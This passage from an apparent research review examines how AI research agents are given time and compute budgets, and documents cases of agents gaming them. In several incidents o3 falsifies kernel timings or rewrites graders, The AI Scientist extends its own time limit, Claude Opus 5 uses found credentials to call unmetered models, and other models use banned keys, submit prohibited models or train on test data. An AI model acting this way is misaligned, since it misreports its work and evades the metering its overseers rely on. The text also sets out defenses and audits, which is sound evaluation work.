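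Cost appears separately as dollars at dated prices, tokens, steps and time. Anyone who claims that one agent is better overall has to state the exchange rates between quality and cost at which this holds. If J is the raw score in the example above, B's 32-hour result beats all of A's results as long as the quality gain needed to justify doubling the cost is less than 19%. When Dong and colleagues combined quality and cost into one number on ALE-Bench and varied the exchange rate from 0.5 to 2, 129 of 137 neighboring pairs of models changed places. This is strong evidence against hiding the exchange rate inside a formula.

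### One number or a curve

A single score is still useful because leaderboards rank agents and training usually requires a single reward. If designers choose the formula in advance, developers also can't pick the budget that makes their own agent look best. A curve of scores at different budgets takes longer to produce, since testing an agent at 2, 8 and 32 hours takes 42 hours per task, instead of 8 for the 8-hour test alone.

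But a single number can't show that A and B are good at different things. Readers can use the curve and their own prices to calculate most of the scores in the table, but they can't recover the curve from a single score. There is more reason to publish the curve when results depend heavily on spending. On *TwinLab-Bench* (2026), which tests AI scientists in simulated laboratories, scores tend to rise with the logarithm of cost.

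A curve's shape also depends on how an agent uses its time. According to joelbkr, the score from a single long attempt at a RE-Bench task typically levels off, unlike the best-of-k scores described earlier. The same model could therefore produce curves with different shapes, so a published curve should come with a description of the scaffold and how it divided time between attempts.

For most research benchmarks, the best compromise is probably to rank agents by their score at one budget cap, announced in advance, and to publish results at other budgets too. This also avoids the extra incentive to under-report compute that comes with subtracting a compute penalty from the score or dividing the score by compute. Time to target is a better main score when speed is the goal, as with training algorithms, and everyone uses the same hardware.

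## Cheating on the measurement of time and speed

A research agent can cheat on the time limit for its own work or on the measured speed of its finished program. Nearly all documented cases involve the program's speed.

Cheating to gain working time helps an agent only if the time limit was constraining it, but when the score is based on speed, a false time reading improves the score directly. On the RE-Bench task scored by the natural logarithm of a script's running time, if the original script takes 100 seconds, the best honest version, at 25 seconds, would improve the score by 1.4, while a false reading of one second would improve it by 4.6.

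### The AI Scientist's time limit

The best-known case of an agent changing its own time limit dates from 2024. The Japanese company Sakana AI and its university collaborators had built a system that proposes machine-learning ideas, runs experiments and writes papers about them. *The AI Scientist* (2024) reports that when experiments exceeded their time limit, the system sometimes edited the code to extend the limit instead of making the experiment faster. In one run it changed the limit from two hours to four, according to a firsthand account that Dharna, Lu and colleagues (2026) collected in *AI Finds A Way*. In another run, it added a command that made the experiment script relaunch itself, and the copies multiplied until somebody stopped them by hand.

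The developers described these as sneaky attempts to run code for longer and increase the chance of success. Jimmy Koppel, quoted in Astral Codex Ten's *Sakana, Strawberry, and Scary AI*, offered a simpler explanation. The system's coding tool shows a language model an error message and prompts it for a fix. Here the error was a timeout after 7,200 seconds, and one obvious fix was a longer timeout. The model's stated reason for relaunching the script was just as ordinary: to start the next experiment when the current one finished.

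It is also unclear whether the system broke a rule. No known instruction told it to leave the time limit alone. In the released code, the limit is in a separate program from the experiment script that the model edits. But the incident seems to come from an earlier version, and its log has not been released. The edit may have changed a limit on the system, or only some timing code inside an experiment that the system was supposed to edit. The 2024 paper also describes minimal sandboxing (isolation from the rest of the computer), while the 2026 account describes a controlled sandbox.

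Koppel's explanation seems more likely, but if an agent can edit the file that contains its time limit, a misguided repair can give it extra compute just as a deliberate violation can.

### Falsified timings on RE-Bench

The evidence of deliberate cheating is stronger in METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking*, published in June 2025. In one task, OpenAI's o3 had to write a fast kernel, a small program that runs on a GPU. A GPU works separately from the main processor, so an accurate timer has to wait for the GPU to finish. o3 disabled this wait. Its program also searched the running grader for the correct answer, which the grader had already calculated, and returned it. The kernel appeared to be correct and almost infinitely fast.

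In another run, o3 changed how the grader compared answers, so that any answer counted as a match. Its program could then return an almost empty result in about zero milliseconds. o3 did not alter the timer, but the measured time was meaningless because the program had skipped the work.

METR found that o3 eventually cheated in every run of one RE-Bench task. On HCAST, METR's broader collection of software tasks, it cheated in 0.7% of runs. The rate across RE-Bench was more than 43 times as high, or about 30%. These figures include failed attempts to cheat, and METR thought it had probably missed others. The runs used an early version of o3, but METR saw similar behavior in the released version.

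One possible reason for the difference is that o3 could read RE-Bench's entire scoring function. This made the function easier to bypass, and METR suggests it may also have prompted the model to consider doing so. But RE-Bench tasks are harder than those in HCAST, and METR ran them with a different scaffold. The ratio of 43 therefore can't show how much of the cheating came from the visible scoring code or from scoring agents on speed.

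A misunderstanding of the task can't easily explain why o3 falsified the kernel timing. When METR asked o3 ten times whether its plan followed the user's intention, it answered no every time. On some other tasks, o3 consistently said that its actions were what the user wanted, so those cases were less clear.

### Instructions and warnings

METR then tested whether different instructions would stop the cheating. It used a RE-Bench task called Optimize LLM Foundry, in which the agent must speed up a script that fine-tunes a language model while keeping the resulting model almost the same. An agent can cheat by skipping the training and copying the reference model.

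METR tried four additions to o3's instructions, with 20 runs of each. Telling o3 to solve the task in the intended way, not to cheat, or not to reward hack made almost no difference, and o3 still planned to cheat in most runs. When the fourth addition presented the task as helping scientists with research that had real-world consequences, o3 planned to cheat in 14 of 20 runs.

These counts cover plans that o3 described in its first response, whether or not it would have carried them out. METR also thought the scientific scenario was contrived enough for o3 to notice. The result shows that describing the work as important did not prevent cheating in a test, but it is much weaker evidence of how often o3 would cheat in a real laboratory.

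A participant in BlueDot's AI safety course repeated the experiment as a one-week project. With the standard instructions, o3 cheated in all ten runs. Adding a sentence that ruled out copying the reference model didn't help, and neither did longer, clearer instructions. A warning that any attempt to cheat would lead to disqualification reduced the cheating to three runs in ten. When the participant rewrote the task as a casual request from a colleague, without the warning, o3 went back to cheating.

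If the warning had no effect, a difference as large as ten versus three would arise by chance only about three times in 1,000. This figure overstates the evidence somewhat because the participant tried several prompts. The participant also used another language model to identify cheating, and had checked that model on only a few examples.

Unlike METR's instructions, the disqualification warning threatens a consequence for cheating, like the detection penalties discussed earlier. The replication therefore fits with o3 pursuing a high score. But the word "disqualification" may also have made o3 treat the task as a contest with rules, and ten runs are too few to distinguish between these explanations.

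### Kernels that are fast only in the test

A speed score can be misleading even if the agent doesn't tamper with the timer or the grader, because a kernel that runs quickly on the test input may slow down or crash inside a real program. In September 2026, Srikanth and colleagues measured how often this happened with kernels optimized by their self-rewriting research agents. The test timed the kernels in isolation. The researchers then inserted them into training runs for GPT-2 (a small language model) and two types of image model, and measured the speed again.

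They counted a kernel as a hack if its speedup in isolation exceeded 1.02 times and either less than half of that speedup remained in training or the kernel crashed there. They applied this test to 38 pairings of a kernel with a training run, averaging the speeds over three attempts.

| Research agent | Share counted as hacks | Pairings out of 38 |
|---|---|---|
| Original agent | 55% | 21 |
| Version from midway through the rewriting | 39% | 15 |
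| Final version | 32% | 12 |
| Agent engineered by people | 39% | 15 |

The fall from 21 to 12 is substantial, but the final version's lead over the human-engineered agent is only three pairings. The final version's instructions included a reminder that hidden tests would score its solutions and that it should prefer robust approaches. This reminder may have reduced the hacks, but the researchers didn't test which changes were responsible.

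This definition doesn't depend on intent, and it may count some honest work as hacking. Suppose a kernel accounts for a tenth of the training time and an agent really makes it three times as fast. The whole training run becomes only about 7% faster, so the kernel would count as a hack if the comparison uses the speed of the whole run. The rates are therefore better evidence of how far to trust isolated speed tests than of how often agents try to cheat on them.

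An appendix to *SpecBench* by Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026) contains an earlier study by the same group, which counted kernels that ran faster in isolation but no faster in training. Under the standard setup, this happened in 70.5% of cases for GPT-5.1 Codex, 81.0% for Gemini 3 Pro and 84.0% for Claude Opus 4.5. These rates aren't directly comparable with those in the table, because the earlier study used a different definition and different models, and gave agents 100 steps instead of 20.

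After ten steps, the share of tasks with a gain in isolation was 26.4 percentage points higher than the share with a gain in training. After 100 steps, the difference was 57.8 points. Zhao and colleagues suggest that agents find most of the real improvements early, and that later search increasingly favors kernels that do well only on the test. A larger budget can therefore make a speed score less reliable even as the score rises.

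Asking the agent to review its own work for signs of hacking after each apparent improvement reduced the average hacking rate on kernels from 78.5% to 59.1%, but raised the rate on a separate set of programming contests from 44.1% to 64.8%.

Some hacks falsify the work instead of the timing, so even perfectly accurate timing would not detect them. *Fine-Tuning GPT-5 for GPU Kernel Generation* (2026) describes several that appeared while a model was learning to write kernels. In one, the model's program called the standard routine that it should have replaced. In others, it ran a custom kernel and ignored the result, or defined a kernel and never used it.

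An agent that changes a grader isn't necessarily cheating. In the experiment by Srikanth and colleagues, the system found that one scoring script crashed on every test case if any single case failed. It patched the script so that one failure no longer affected the other cases. The patch could raise the system's score, but it also fixed a real fault.

### A speed requirement that no honest program could meet

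Students in a Harvard course on AI safety tested what agents do when a speed requirement becomes impossible. They asked four models to write a Python program that sorted lists of up to 10,000 numbers, under four different time limits. Python's built-in sorting function could easily meet the two looser limits. The two tighter ones, starting at 0.1 milliseconds, were impossible to meet honestly.

The students combined these four limits with three levels of threat and two sets of rules. The threatened penalty for failure was shutdown and replacement in some prompts and restricted autonomy in others, and the rest contained no threat. Half of the prompts explicitly prohibited changes to the tests, time limits or evaluation. The students tested each model once on each of the 24 combinations.

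No model cheated in the 48 runs with achievable limits. With impossible limits, the models cheated in 34 of 48 runs.

| Model | Runs with cheating, out of 12 with an impossible limit |
|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 12 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 10 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 10 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 2 |

All four models cheated at least once despite being explicitly told not to. They raised the time limit, altered the clock, or stored the sorted lists in advance. GPT-5 mini also wrote programs that delayed the sorting until the timer had stopped. The models acknowledged that they were cheating in 24 of the 34 cases. In many of the others, they treated the impossible limit as a bug and said they were fixing it, much as The AI Scientist may have done.

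The contrast between possible and impossible limits is far too large to be chance. But the individual rates are weak evidence, because each combination had only one run and the prompts were leading. They encouraged the models to consider every possibility, and few companies would shut down an AI system because it couldn't sort a list in 0.1 milliseconds. In eight of its 24 runs, Claude Opus 4 wrote that it might be in a test.

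When the students removed the most leading language and added stricter rules, the total fell from 34 cases to 24, even though each model did 36 runs instead of 24. The new wording affected the models differently. Claude Opus 4 went from ten cases to one and Llama 4 Maverick rose from two to five, while Gemini 2.5 Pro stayed at ten.

The main result does agree with the results from the more realistic office tasks described earlier, where models took more shortcuts when the approved procedure could not succeed. A designer who scores agents on speed should check that an honest solution can meet the speed requirement, and give the agent a way to report that it can't meet it.

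The students varied the time limit for the sorting program but not the agents' own working time, so this experiment, like METR's, is evidence about cheating on a speed score.

### Human participants who started their clocks late

METR paid its human participants more for better scores, which gave them a reason to cheat too. It knows of only one case in which a person used the kind of hack it saw from models. But on rare occasions, people failed to start their clocks on time. METR points out that people have more obvious ways to cheat than models do, and might have used cleverer methods if the obvious ones had been unavailable.

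If people have a fixed eight hours, starting the timer late gives them uncounted extra time and makes the AI agents look worse by comparison. If the test measures how long people need to finish a task, a late start makes the task look shorter than it was, so estimates of the longest tasks that AI systems can handle would be too low. METR describes such cases as rare, so the effect on its published results is probably small.

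These late starts are closer to budget gaming than most of the AI cases are, because they hide extra working time.

### Whether the agents wanted more compute

The speed cases are poor evidence that agents seek compute, because the cheating usually reduced the amount they used. o3's kernel returned an existing answer without doing the calculation on the GPU, and an agent that copies a reference model avoids a training run. Seeking a high score explains both behaviors better than seeking more compute.

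METR's tests gave o3 no reward for its scores. METR infers that the model learned to cheat during training, where similar tricks earned rewards, and carried the behavior over to the tests. o3 may have been aiming for high scores, or it may have picked up a habit of looking for weaknesses in graders.

The AI Scientist tried to get more running time, but the timeout message is enough to explain its edit. None of these cases shows an agent seeking compute for its own sake, but the instrumental argument is only that agents will seek it as a means to a higher score. o3's behavior supports one part of that argument, that some models will knowingly go against a user's intentions to raise their score. It doesn't test whether agents will seek compute, because o3 had an easier way to raise its score.

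A better test would give agents a research task with a time limit that they are able but not permitted to extend. Researchers would vary whether extra time could improve the score and whether the agent saw a timeout error. An agent that pursues the score should extend the limit only when it expects the extra time to help. An agent that only fixes errors should extend it mainly after a timeout message, even if the extra time is useless. If an agent extended the limit without seeing an error or having any way to improve its score, that would be some evidence that it seeks compute for its own sake, although researchers would first have to rule out confusion about the task.

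## Using resources that the budget does not count

Instead of tampering with the clock, an agent can use a resource that the budget does not count. The clearest known case comes from RSIGym, the environment in which research agents had $500 per benchmark to improve a small open model. Meng and colleagues designed it to meter almost all of an agent's experiments, but shortly after one run began, the agent found a way around the meter.

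### How RSIGym counts spending

The research agent works in a container with CPUs but no GPU. It keeps its notes, data and code there and sends heavy work to five paid services. The first trains the target model, and the second runs it in its original or trained form. The third gives access to frontier models, which can write training examples or judge answers. The fourth scores a candidate system on the benchmark, and the fifth rents out temporary machines for other work, such as running tests.

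All five services rely on a shared authorization service, which gives each run a single key and tracks the key's permissions and remaining budget. Each service checks the key before doing any work and afterwards reports the cost to the authorization service, which records it in an itemized ledger. The agent sees what each call cost and can look up its balance at any time. When the money runs out, the services reject further paid work and stop any training job in progress. The key also determines which frontier models the agent may use. In the run described below, the only permitted teacher (a model that writes training examples for another) was Claude Opus 5, which was also the research agent.

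The $500 budget did not cover the research agent's own reasoning, which Meng and colleagues paid for separately, so an agent could reason for longer without giving up a training run. They kept the credentials for the five services' outside providers away from the agent, but its container held the credentials for its own model.

### The run that bypassed the ledger

Soon after starting, Opus 5 found these credentials and used them to send requests to about 14 models. It wrote scripts that checked its RSIGym balance before and after each request. The balance did not change, which confirmed that the agent could use outside models without spending its budget. The agent had also bypassed the limit of one permitted teacher.

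A second AI agent monitoring the run in real time reported the requests, and Meng and colleagues stopped the run. By then Opus 5 had made 15 successful requests, using about 102,000 tokens worth $0.06 at list prices. It had not yet submitted a system, and Meng and colleagues excluded the run from their results.

Six cents is about 0.01% of the budget, far too little to affect a score. Fifteen requests would not have produced much training data either; the training sets DeepSeek V4.1 Flash built in the same experiment had a median of 472 examples. Opus 5 seems to have only been testing the channel. If the run had continued, Opus 5 could have had outside models write its training data for free and spent the whole $500 on training and evaluation, but nobody knows whether it would have.

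### Two violations on PostTrainBench

Two of PostTrainBench's seven tests, on creative writing and health advice, need an OpenAI model to grade the answers, so the agent's workspace contains an OpenAI access key. To stop agents from using the key to produce training data, Rank and colleagues added a notice to the evaluation script saying that the key was for that script only. Such keys are normal in these benchmarks. *ResearchGym* (2026), which limits agents to 12 hours and $10 of language-model calls, also gives them keys for a model library, a literature database, Kaggle and a web search service.

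In one run, GPT-5.1 Codex Max had to improve the creative writing of a small base model, Qwen3-4B. About two and a half hours in, it noted that it was not allowed to generate training data with OpenAI's models, and it switched to public datasets. The next several hours of training failed, with Qwen3-4B producing garbled text. Around hour seven, with about three hours left, the agent considered having an OpenAI model write 200 to 500 prompts and responses in several languages. It then ran a script that requested them from GPT-4o mini, without mentioning the ban again.

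In another run, Kimi K2.5 had to fine-tune the base version of Qwen3-1.7B. After repeated attempts produced garbage, it submitted the instruction-tuned version that Qwen's developers had already released, which its instructions specifically prohibited. Kimi did not hide this, and a comment in its script read, "we'll use the instruct model as our final submission."

There may have been other cases. *Aligning Autoresearch* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2026) reports that PostTrainBench's team re-audited its leaderboard after agents had trained on the output of outside models and submitted instruction-tuned models as their own work. The paper gives no counts, and the re-audit may include the two runs above.

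### Borrowed compute and leaked answers

Both violations brought in compute that the ten-hour cap was meant to exclude. GPT-5.1 Codex Max used OpenAI's hardware when it called GPT-4o mini, and the examples it got back carried over some of what GPT-4o mini had learned in its much larger training. Kimi brought in outside compute more directly, by submitting a model that Qwen's developers had already post-trained. If that post-training took thousands of GPU-hours, as is typical for official models, it used at least a hundred times as much compute as Kimi's budget allowed.

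PostTrainBench's rules do allow some outside compute, however. Agents may use public datasets, which stronger models might have written. They may also write training examples themselves, as Claude Opus 4.5 did when it made up patients' questions and suitable answers for the health test. That text also came from a provider's hardware, and the budget did not count it. It differs from the banned use of GPT-4o mini mainly in that the rules allowed it.

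Vals AI's *Vals RSI Index* (2026) has different rules on outside resources. In its post-training task, agents have 30 hours on sixteen GPUs and $100 in credits for calling outside models. Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3 all had stronger models write training examples, which is a permitted use of the budget. The submitted model must still be derived from the one provided, so Kimi K2.5's substitution would break the rules of both benchmarks.

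Training on test questions is a different fault because it gives the model answers rather than extra compute. Without a cap, an agent could in principle generate its own training examples or do full post-training itself, but training on the test questions would make the score misleading at any budget. This kind of cheating can also take very little compute. MiniMax M2.5 loaded all 448 questions of GPQA, the science test, and repeated them ten times so that the target model would memorize them.

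Rank and colleagues found many more cases of leaked test data than of borrowed compute. When they extended the benchmark to more agents, a language model judge raised 23 contamination flags across five of them. Claude Opus 4.6 received 12 flags in 84 runs, eight of them on the HumanEval coding test, and in one case it renamed functions, which disguised the copying. GPT-5.3 Codex received one flag, the other three flagged agents received ten in total, and Gemini 3.1 Pro received none. The same audit found one model substitution. It may have missed unauthorized use of the OpenAI key, because the judge's instructions covered only test data and the choice of model.

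### Evasion, exploration, forgetting and ambiguity

The balance checks are the best evidence that Opus 5 deliberately evaded its budget, because an agent could get another model's help without finding out whether RSIGym would record the call. But a careful agent might make the same checks to avoid spending money by accident.

The timing and the small amounts fit exploration better. Opus 5 made the requests near the start, when it still had most of its money, and its 15 successful requests averaged only about one per model. *Agent in a Bottle* (Sonthalia, Puerto and colleagues, 2026) lists Opus 5's price as $5 per million input tokens and $25 per million output tokens. At those rates, 102,000 tokens would have cost at least $0.51 without a caching discount. Most of the requests therefore probably went to cheaper models, which looks more like a survey of the available models than a search for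 the strongest teacher.

In an RSIGym run without internet access, Opus 5 also tried to connect an evaluation job to a model endpoint of its own that would have recorded the incoming requests. Network restrictions blocked the attempt. Saving money was not the obvious aim in this run. A general habit of probing the environment would explain both runs, but it wouldn't make the bypass harmless, because an agent that finds an unmetered channel by exploring can then use it.

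The rule may have been unclear as well. Meng and colleagues enforced the one-teacher limit through the platform's permissions, and they do not report telling the agent that its other credentials were off limits. Opus 5 could have concluded that it was free to use anything in its container. But it checked whether its requests would count against the budget, so it probably understood that the budget was supposed to limit such requests. It seems most likely that Opus 5 was deliberately testing the meter. It may have planned to exploit the gap, but that is unproven.

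Forgetting is more plausible for GPT-5.1 Codex Max. Rank and colleagues suspect that the ban was no longer in the model's context. The context window holds 400,000 tokens, and the model's runs averaged about 960,000 at the default setting, so its scaffold has to condense earlier work. The ban was also easy to lose because it was in the evaluation script, not in the rules given to the agent at the start.

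The log doesn't show whether the agent forgot the ban or remembered it and ignored it. The agent broke the rule after hours of failure, when it would also have been most tempted to ignore a ban it remembered. In either case, it might not have mentioned the ban. Repeating the rule at hour seven would have helped to distinguish the two explanations. In another PostTrainBench run, a Claude model noticed that an instruction-tuned Qwen model was good at function calling, rechecked its instructions and stayed with the base model as required.

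Kimi seems to have put submitting a working model ahead of following the rule, rather than forgetting the rule or trying to hide the violation. The penalty is also a weak deterrent after failed training, even when detection is likely, because a run that is caught gets the base model's score and an honest submission may score no higher. Kimi may not have known about the penalty, though, and nothing in its comment suggests that it made this calculation.

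Other agents have responded honestly when training failed. In Vals AI's post-training task, Kimi K3 found that all its trained versions did worse than the original model, so it submitted the original unchanged. Claude Fable 5.1 also rejected its trained versions, but added better instructions to the original model, which raised that model's score from 35.4% to 40.0%.

Ambiguity better explains some cases of training on leaked test data. The section of the function-calling dataset labeled "train" contains the test questions, and GPT-5.1 Codex Max often trained on it, apparently without realizing this. An agent may also take the absence of a rule as permission. *BAITBENCH* (Prasad, Anto and colleagues, 2026) removed four of PostTrainBench's explicit prohibitions, and agents cheated in four of five runs, compared with none of four when the rules were present. The runs without the rules also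 had shorter time limits on average, which may explain part of the difference.

Explicit rules do not always reduce cheating much. In their main experiment, Prasad and colleagues planted shortcuts in small data-analysis tasks, and a warning against using them reduced cheating only from 60.2% to 54.0% of runs. By contrast, Li and colleagues found in preliminary tests that agents rarely cheated when their instructions explicitly prohibited it.

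### How often agents bypass budgets

These cases show that bypassing a budget is possible, but they are little evidence of how often it happens. Meng and colleagues report results from 41 runs. Counting the excluded run, the bypass rate is one in 42 overall and one in 14 for runs with Opus 5 as the research agent. If the 42 runs were independent and equally likely to produce a bypass, the true rate could plausibly be from about 0.1% to 13%. The runs used different agents and tasks, so even that range is too precise. The range also assumes that the monitoring agent missed no bypasses.

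PostTrainBench has no meaningful rate for unauthorized use of the OpenAI key because the judge wasn't instructed to check for it. Other audits may have the same gap. Li and colleagues classify cheating by research agents into eight types, including fabricated results and altered graders, but none of the types covers evading a budget. They count using pretrained models as legitimate, which is correct for many tasks but not for those that require an agent to train its own model.

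### Whether the cap caused the violations

None of these studies tested whether the agents would have behaved differently without a cap. Opus 5 was not yet constrained by its RSIGym budget when it sent the requests, and it left about a quarter of its money unspent across the main experiment. It might have expected to run short later. But even with an unlimited budget, the credentials would have given it access to teachers that the platform did not allow.

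With more time, GPT-5.1 Codex Max might have fixed its training, or it might have kept failing and called GPT-4o mini anyway. Downloading a finished model would have been easier for Kimi than training one, whatever the time limit. The cap may have made both violations more attractive, but the failed training could have been enough without it.

Agents can cheat even when more compute would not help them. Prasad and colleagues found cheating in 57.1% of runs on tasks where honest work could not score above a fixed ceiling. In two of the three tasks, agents had to predict values that the permitted data only partly determined, and in the third the labels were random. In a separate preliminary test, the researchers gave agents running Karpathy's autoresearch less compute per experiment, put them under pressure and set unattainable targets, but saw no clear cheating. The test was small, but it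 does not support the idea that tighter compute limits are enough to make agents cheat.

Sonthalia and colleagues gave agents ten hours and five million tokens to process millions of product listings or documents. Calls to the agent's own model counted against the same token budget as its thinking, and the instructions named the only model it could call. The budget cut off 21 of 60 runs, and some results improved greatly when the researchers repeated those runs without the cutoff. On a test of detecting AI-written text, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, Opus 5's average rose from 0.71 to 0.93.

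Those agents had good reason to want more tokens, but Sonthalia and colleagues report no attempt to get them outside the budget. Their audit looked only for leaked labels, so it could have missed such an attempt. It found that GLM 5.3 Flash, when blocked from the usual download site, had knowingly used a mirror site to get a detector trained partly on the test dataset. The detector gave the agent the benefit of training compute that its budget did not count, as well as leaked answers. A tight budget may have made the ready-made detector more appealing, but the agent would have had a reason to download it under a loose budget too.

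## Measuring, enforcing and auditing a budget

Enforcing a budget starts before any agent runs, with a list of everything that could raise its score. The designer can meter each item, fix it at the same level for every agent, or forbid it. Anything left off the list becomes an unmetered resource. For a benchmark in which agents post-train a small model, the list might look like this:

| Input | Treatment | Second record to check against |
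|---|---|---|
| GPU-hours | Meter at the job scheduler | Cloud provider's bill |
| Agent's own model | Meter at a proxy that forwards its calls | Model provider's usage report |
| Outside models | Forbid, or meter at the same proxy | Network log |
| CPUs and memory | Give every agent the same machine | Cloud provider's bill |
| Downloaded weights and data | Allow only listed items | Download log |
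| Files from earlier runs | Start each run on a new disk | Checksum of the starting disk |
| Organizers' prompts during the run | Fix in advance | Transcript |

### Timer, grader and time limit

The timer, the ledger and the grader should all be kept where the agent can't modify them. In AgentTime, Ofengenden and Andriushchenko put each agent in a container and run the timer in a supervisor process outside it. The supervisor starts the timer when it delivers the task and stops it when the agent's session ends. The timer is monotonic, so resetting the machine's clock doesn't affect it. An agent can check the time inside its container, but it can't see or change the recorded runtime. The grader also runs outside the container and scores the result after the timer has stopped.

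A session timer doesn't cover jobs that keep running after the session ends. If an agent can start jobs on another machine, the supervisor has to stop those too.

The rules should also state what happens at the limit. TML-bench allows a small grace window after its hard timeout, because timers are not exact, and fails any run that exceeds the window. The grace window should be small relative to the limit. Thirty seconds would add 12.5% to Pinchuk's shortest limit of 240 seconds, but less than 0.1% to a ten-hour limit.

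Failing runs that miss the deadline is simple, but it makes agents stop early to be safe, and one slow file write can void hours of work. For long runs, it is probably better for the supervisor to copy the latest valid submission at the deadline and score that. The agent then gains nothing by running over and loses only its unfinished work.

AgentTime also has a hidden cutoff at twice the longest duration requested for each task. It kept the 41 runs that reached the cutoff and recorded them separately from runs that ended voluntarily. A hidden cutoff works as an emergency stop, but agents can't plan around it, so it is a poor substitute for an announced cap.

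### Authorizing paid calls

A dollar or token limit is harder to enforce than a time limit. As *Agent Contracts* (2026) points out, the number of tokens in a model call is known only after the call returns. A ledger that records costs afterwards can block the next call, but not the one that breaks the limit.

Agents can overspend without cheating. In *Token Budgets*, Khan (2026) collected 63 confirmed incidents from 21 open-source agent projects, many of them caused by programs that kept retrying a failed step. In the worst incident, a user reported about $2,150 of unintended spending. Khan searched for failures, so the collection doesn't measure how often they happen.

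To fix this, Khan reserves money before each call. The program estimates the most the call could cost and blocks the call if that amount exceeds the balance. Otherwise it sets the amount aside, then replaces the estimate with the provider's actual charge when the call returns.

*Agent libOS* (2026), which describes software for running agents, distinguishes a reservation from a simple check of the balance. Suppose an agent has $10 left and starts two calls at once, each of which could cost $6. A simple check approves both, because the balance is still $10 at each check, and the agent may spend $12. A reservation holds $6 for the first call, which leaves too little for the second, so the second is refused. If the first call costs only $1, the other $5 goes back into the balance.

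In Khan's test of agents sharing a budget, a program without proper locking overspent in all 30 trials, while a Python counter that locked the balance during each update never overspent. For a single agent, a four-line counter worked as well as Khan's much more elaborate program, so most benchmarks don't need special software to enforce a budget.

Some calls end without a clear record, for example when the connection drops. *Agent libOS* charges these at the reserved maximum unless a better measurement exists, and releases the money only if it is certain that the call never started. Otherwise an agent could save money by cutting connections before the usage report arrived.

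When an agent hands work to sub-agents, their budgets should be deducted from its own. *Concordat* (2026), another system for running agents, does this, but an early version accepted negative amounts, so giving a sub-agent −$5 would have raised a $10 balance to $15. That version also kept running after the dollar budget had run out. The next release fixed both faults, which show why designers should test a ledger with invalid inputs before relying on it.

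Reservations can block calls the agent could afford, or slow it down. Khan's default method reserves four to six times a call's actual cost. This hardly matters with a $500 budget, but with a $1 budget an agent could be refused a ten-cent call while it still had 40 cents. Counting tokens exactly brings the reservation close to the actual cost but adds 0.9 to 1.7 seconds per call, or 16 to 29 minutes over 1,000 calls. This delay shouldn't count against the agent's time.

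Providers of some reasoning models also bill for hidden reasoning that the usual output limit doesn't restrict. The estimated maximum can be too low for these models, so organizers need the provider's controls on reasoning as well.

### Credentials and clean reruns

These measures fail if the agent can use models or compute that the budget doesn't count. The RSIGym bypass was possible because the container held credentials for the agent's own model. A proxy outside the container could hold the real key and forward only calls to the permitted model. Keys that only the grader needs should stay on the grader's machine.

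After the run, the organizers should copy the submission to a clean machine and score it there with an untouched grader. If the submission is a program meant to run fast, this also gives a reliable measurement of its running time. A clean score doesn't show that a model was trained within the budget, but rerunning the agent's final training script can test this. Repeating three of PostTrainBench's 28 jobs in full would add about 11% to its GPU time, so it is practical to rerun a random sample plus the leading entries. These reruns still wouldn't detect hidden compute used to develop the script.

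The training service's records can fill part of this gap. RSIGym's service keeps the data and loss function from every training run. Meng and colleagues checked where each submitted model came from, searched its training data for overlap with the test, and had a language model review the agent's actions.

### Reconciling the ledger with the bill

The last step is to compare the ledger with the provider's records. Suppose the budget allows 10 GPU-hours, the ledger shows 9.6 and the provider bills for 13.1. The 3.5-hour difference isn't necessarily a violation, because providers charge for some things that a budget may exclude. The auditor matches each charge to a job in the ledger and then looks for the cause of every charge left over. In this invented case, the result is:

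| Charge | GPU-hours |
|---|---|
| Jobs in the ledger | 9.6 |
| Starting and shutting down machines | 1.2 |
| Official scoring after the run | 0.8 |
| Rounding up to the minimum charge | 0.3 |
| One job with no ledger entry | 1.2 |
| Total bill | 13.1 |

If the published rules exclude start-up, scoring and rounding, those account for 2.3 of the 3.5 hours. The remaining 1.2 hours come from one job, which could be an organizer's test, a job missing from the ledger because of a crash, or work that the agent concealed. The key used to start the job and the agent's transcript should show which it was. If an organizer ran it, the recorded 9.6 hours are correct and the score stands. If the agent ran it, the total is 10.8 hours, which is 0.8 hours over the cap whether or not the agent meant to hide the job.

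On the earlier example curve, the 1.2 hours would raise the score from 34.1 to 35.6. The agent could have gained about half a point of that legitimately by using the last 0.4 hours of its allowance.

If the hidden job had lasted only 0.3 hours, the total would have been 9.9 hours, which is within the cap. The capped score would still be a fair result for ten hours, although the organizers would need to fix the gap in the ledger. A score per GPU-hour calculated from the ledger would be about 3% too high.

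Auditors should compare individual charges as well as totals. The unrecorded requests in RSIGym cost six cents, too little to notice in a total, but a list of charges by model would have shown about 14 models that the agent had no permission to call. A bill covers only the accounts that the organizers pay for, so if an agent uses a free service or somebody else's GPU, only the network log or the transcript can reveal it.

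### What defenses achieve

No published experiment seems to have measured how much these steps reduce budget gaming. The closest evidence concerns other kinds of reward hacking.

*Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) tested 13 models on multi-step tasks with natural shortcuts, such as a folder of precomputed answers next to the input files. At first, the models exploited a shortcut in 6.5% of cases. The rate fell to 0.8% after Thaman restricted file access, protected the evaluation files, checked each step and randomized intermediate outputs. Task completion went from 83.2% to 82.8%, so these measures didn't noticeably hinder honest work.

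No single measure accounted for most of the reduction in exploits. Protecting the evaluation reduced them by 41.5% on its own, and restricting file access reduced them by 36.9%.

The true reduction may be smaller, because Thaman's detector looks for known kinds of exploit and the protections block many of the same kinds. A manual check confirmed exploits in 47 of 50 flagged runs and found none in 50 unflagged runs. With a sample that small, up to about 6% of unflagged runs could still contain exploits, which is nearly as high as the original exploit rate. The detector also had no category for hidden compute, and the agents had no network access.

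Every model exploited shortcuts more often on harder versions of the tasks. o3's rate rose from 11.8% to 19.6%, and Claude Sonnet 4.5's from zero to 1.8%. The harder versions had tighter time and memory limits, but also larger datasets, decoys and extra hidden checks, so it isn't clear how much the limits contributed to the increase.

*RewardHackingAgents* (Atinafu and Cohen, 2026) tested two protections, separately and together, on three machine-learning tasks. One scripted attack altered the grader, and the other read the test data during training. Both always worked when there was no protection. Scoring with an untouched copy of the grader stopped only the first attack, and blocking access to the test data stopped only the second. Both attacks failed only when both protections were on. Budgets probably also need more than one protection, since even a perfect timer doesn't stop an agent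 from using a stray access key.

When no attacks were scripted, agents running on two small open models tried to alter the grader in about half of their runs, and never succeeded when it was locked. Atinafu and Cohen count any edit to the evaluation script as an attempt, so some attempts may have been careless rather than dishonest. The rate was the same for both models, and each was run equally often with two agent designs. The rate would also be about half if one design always edited the script and the other never did, so it is weak evidence about agents in general.

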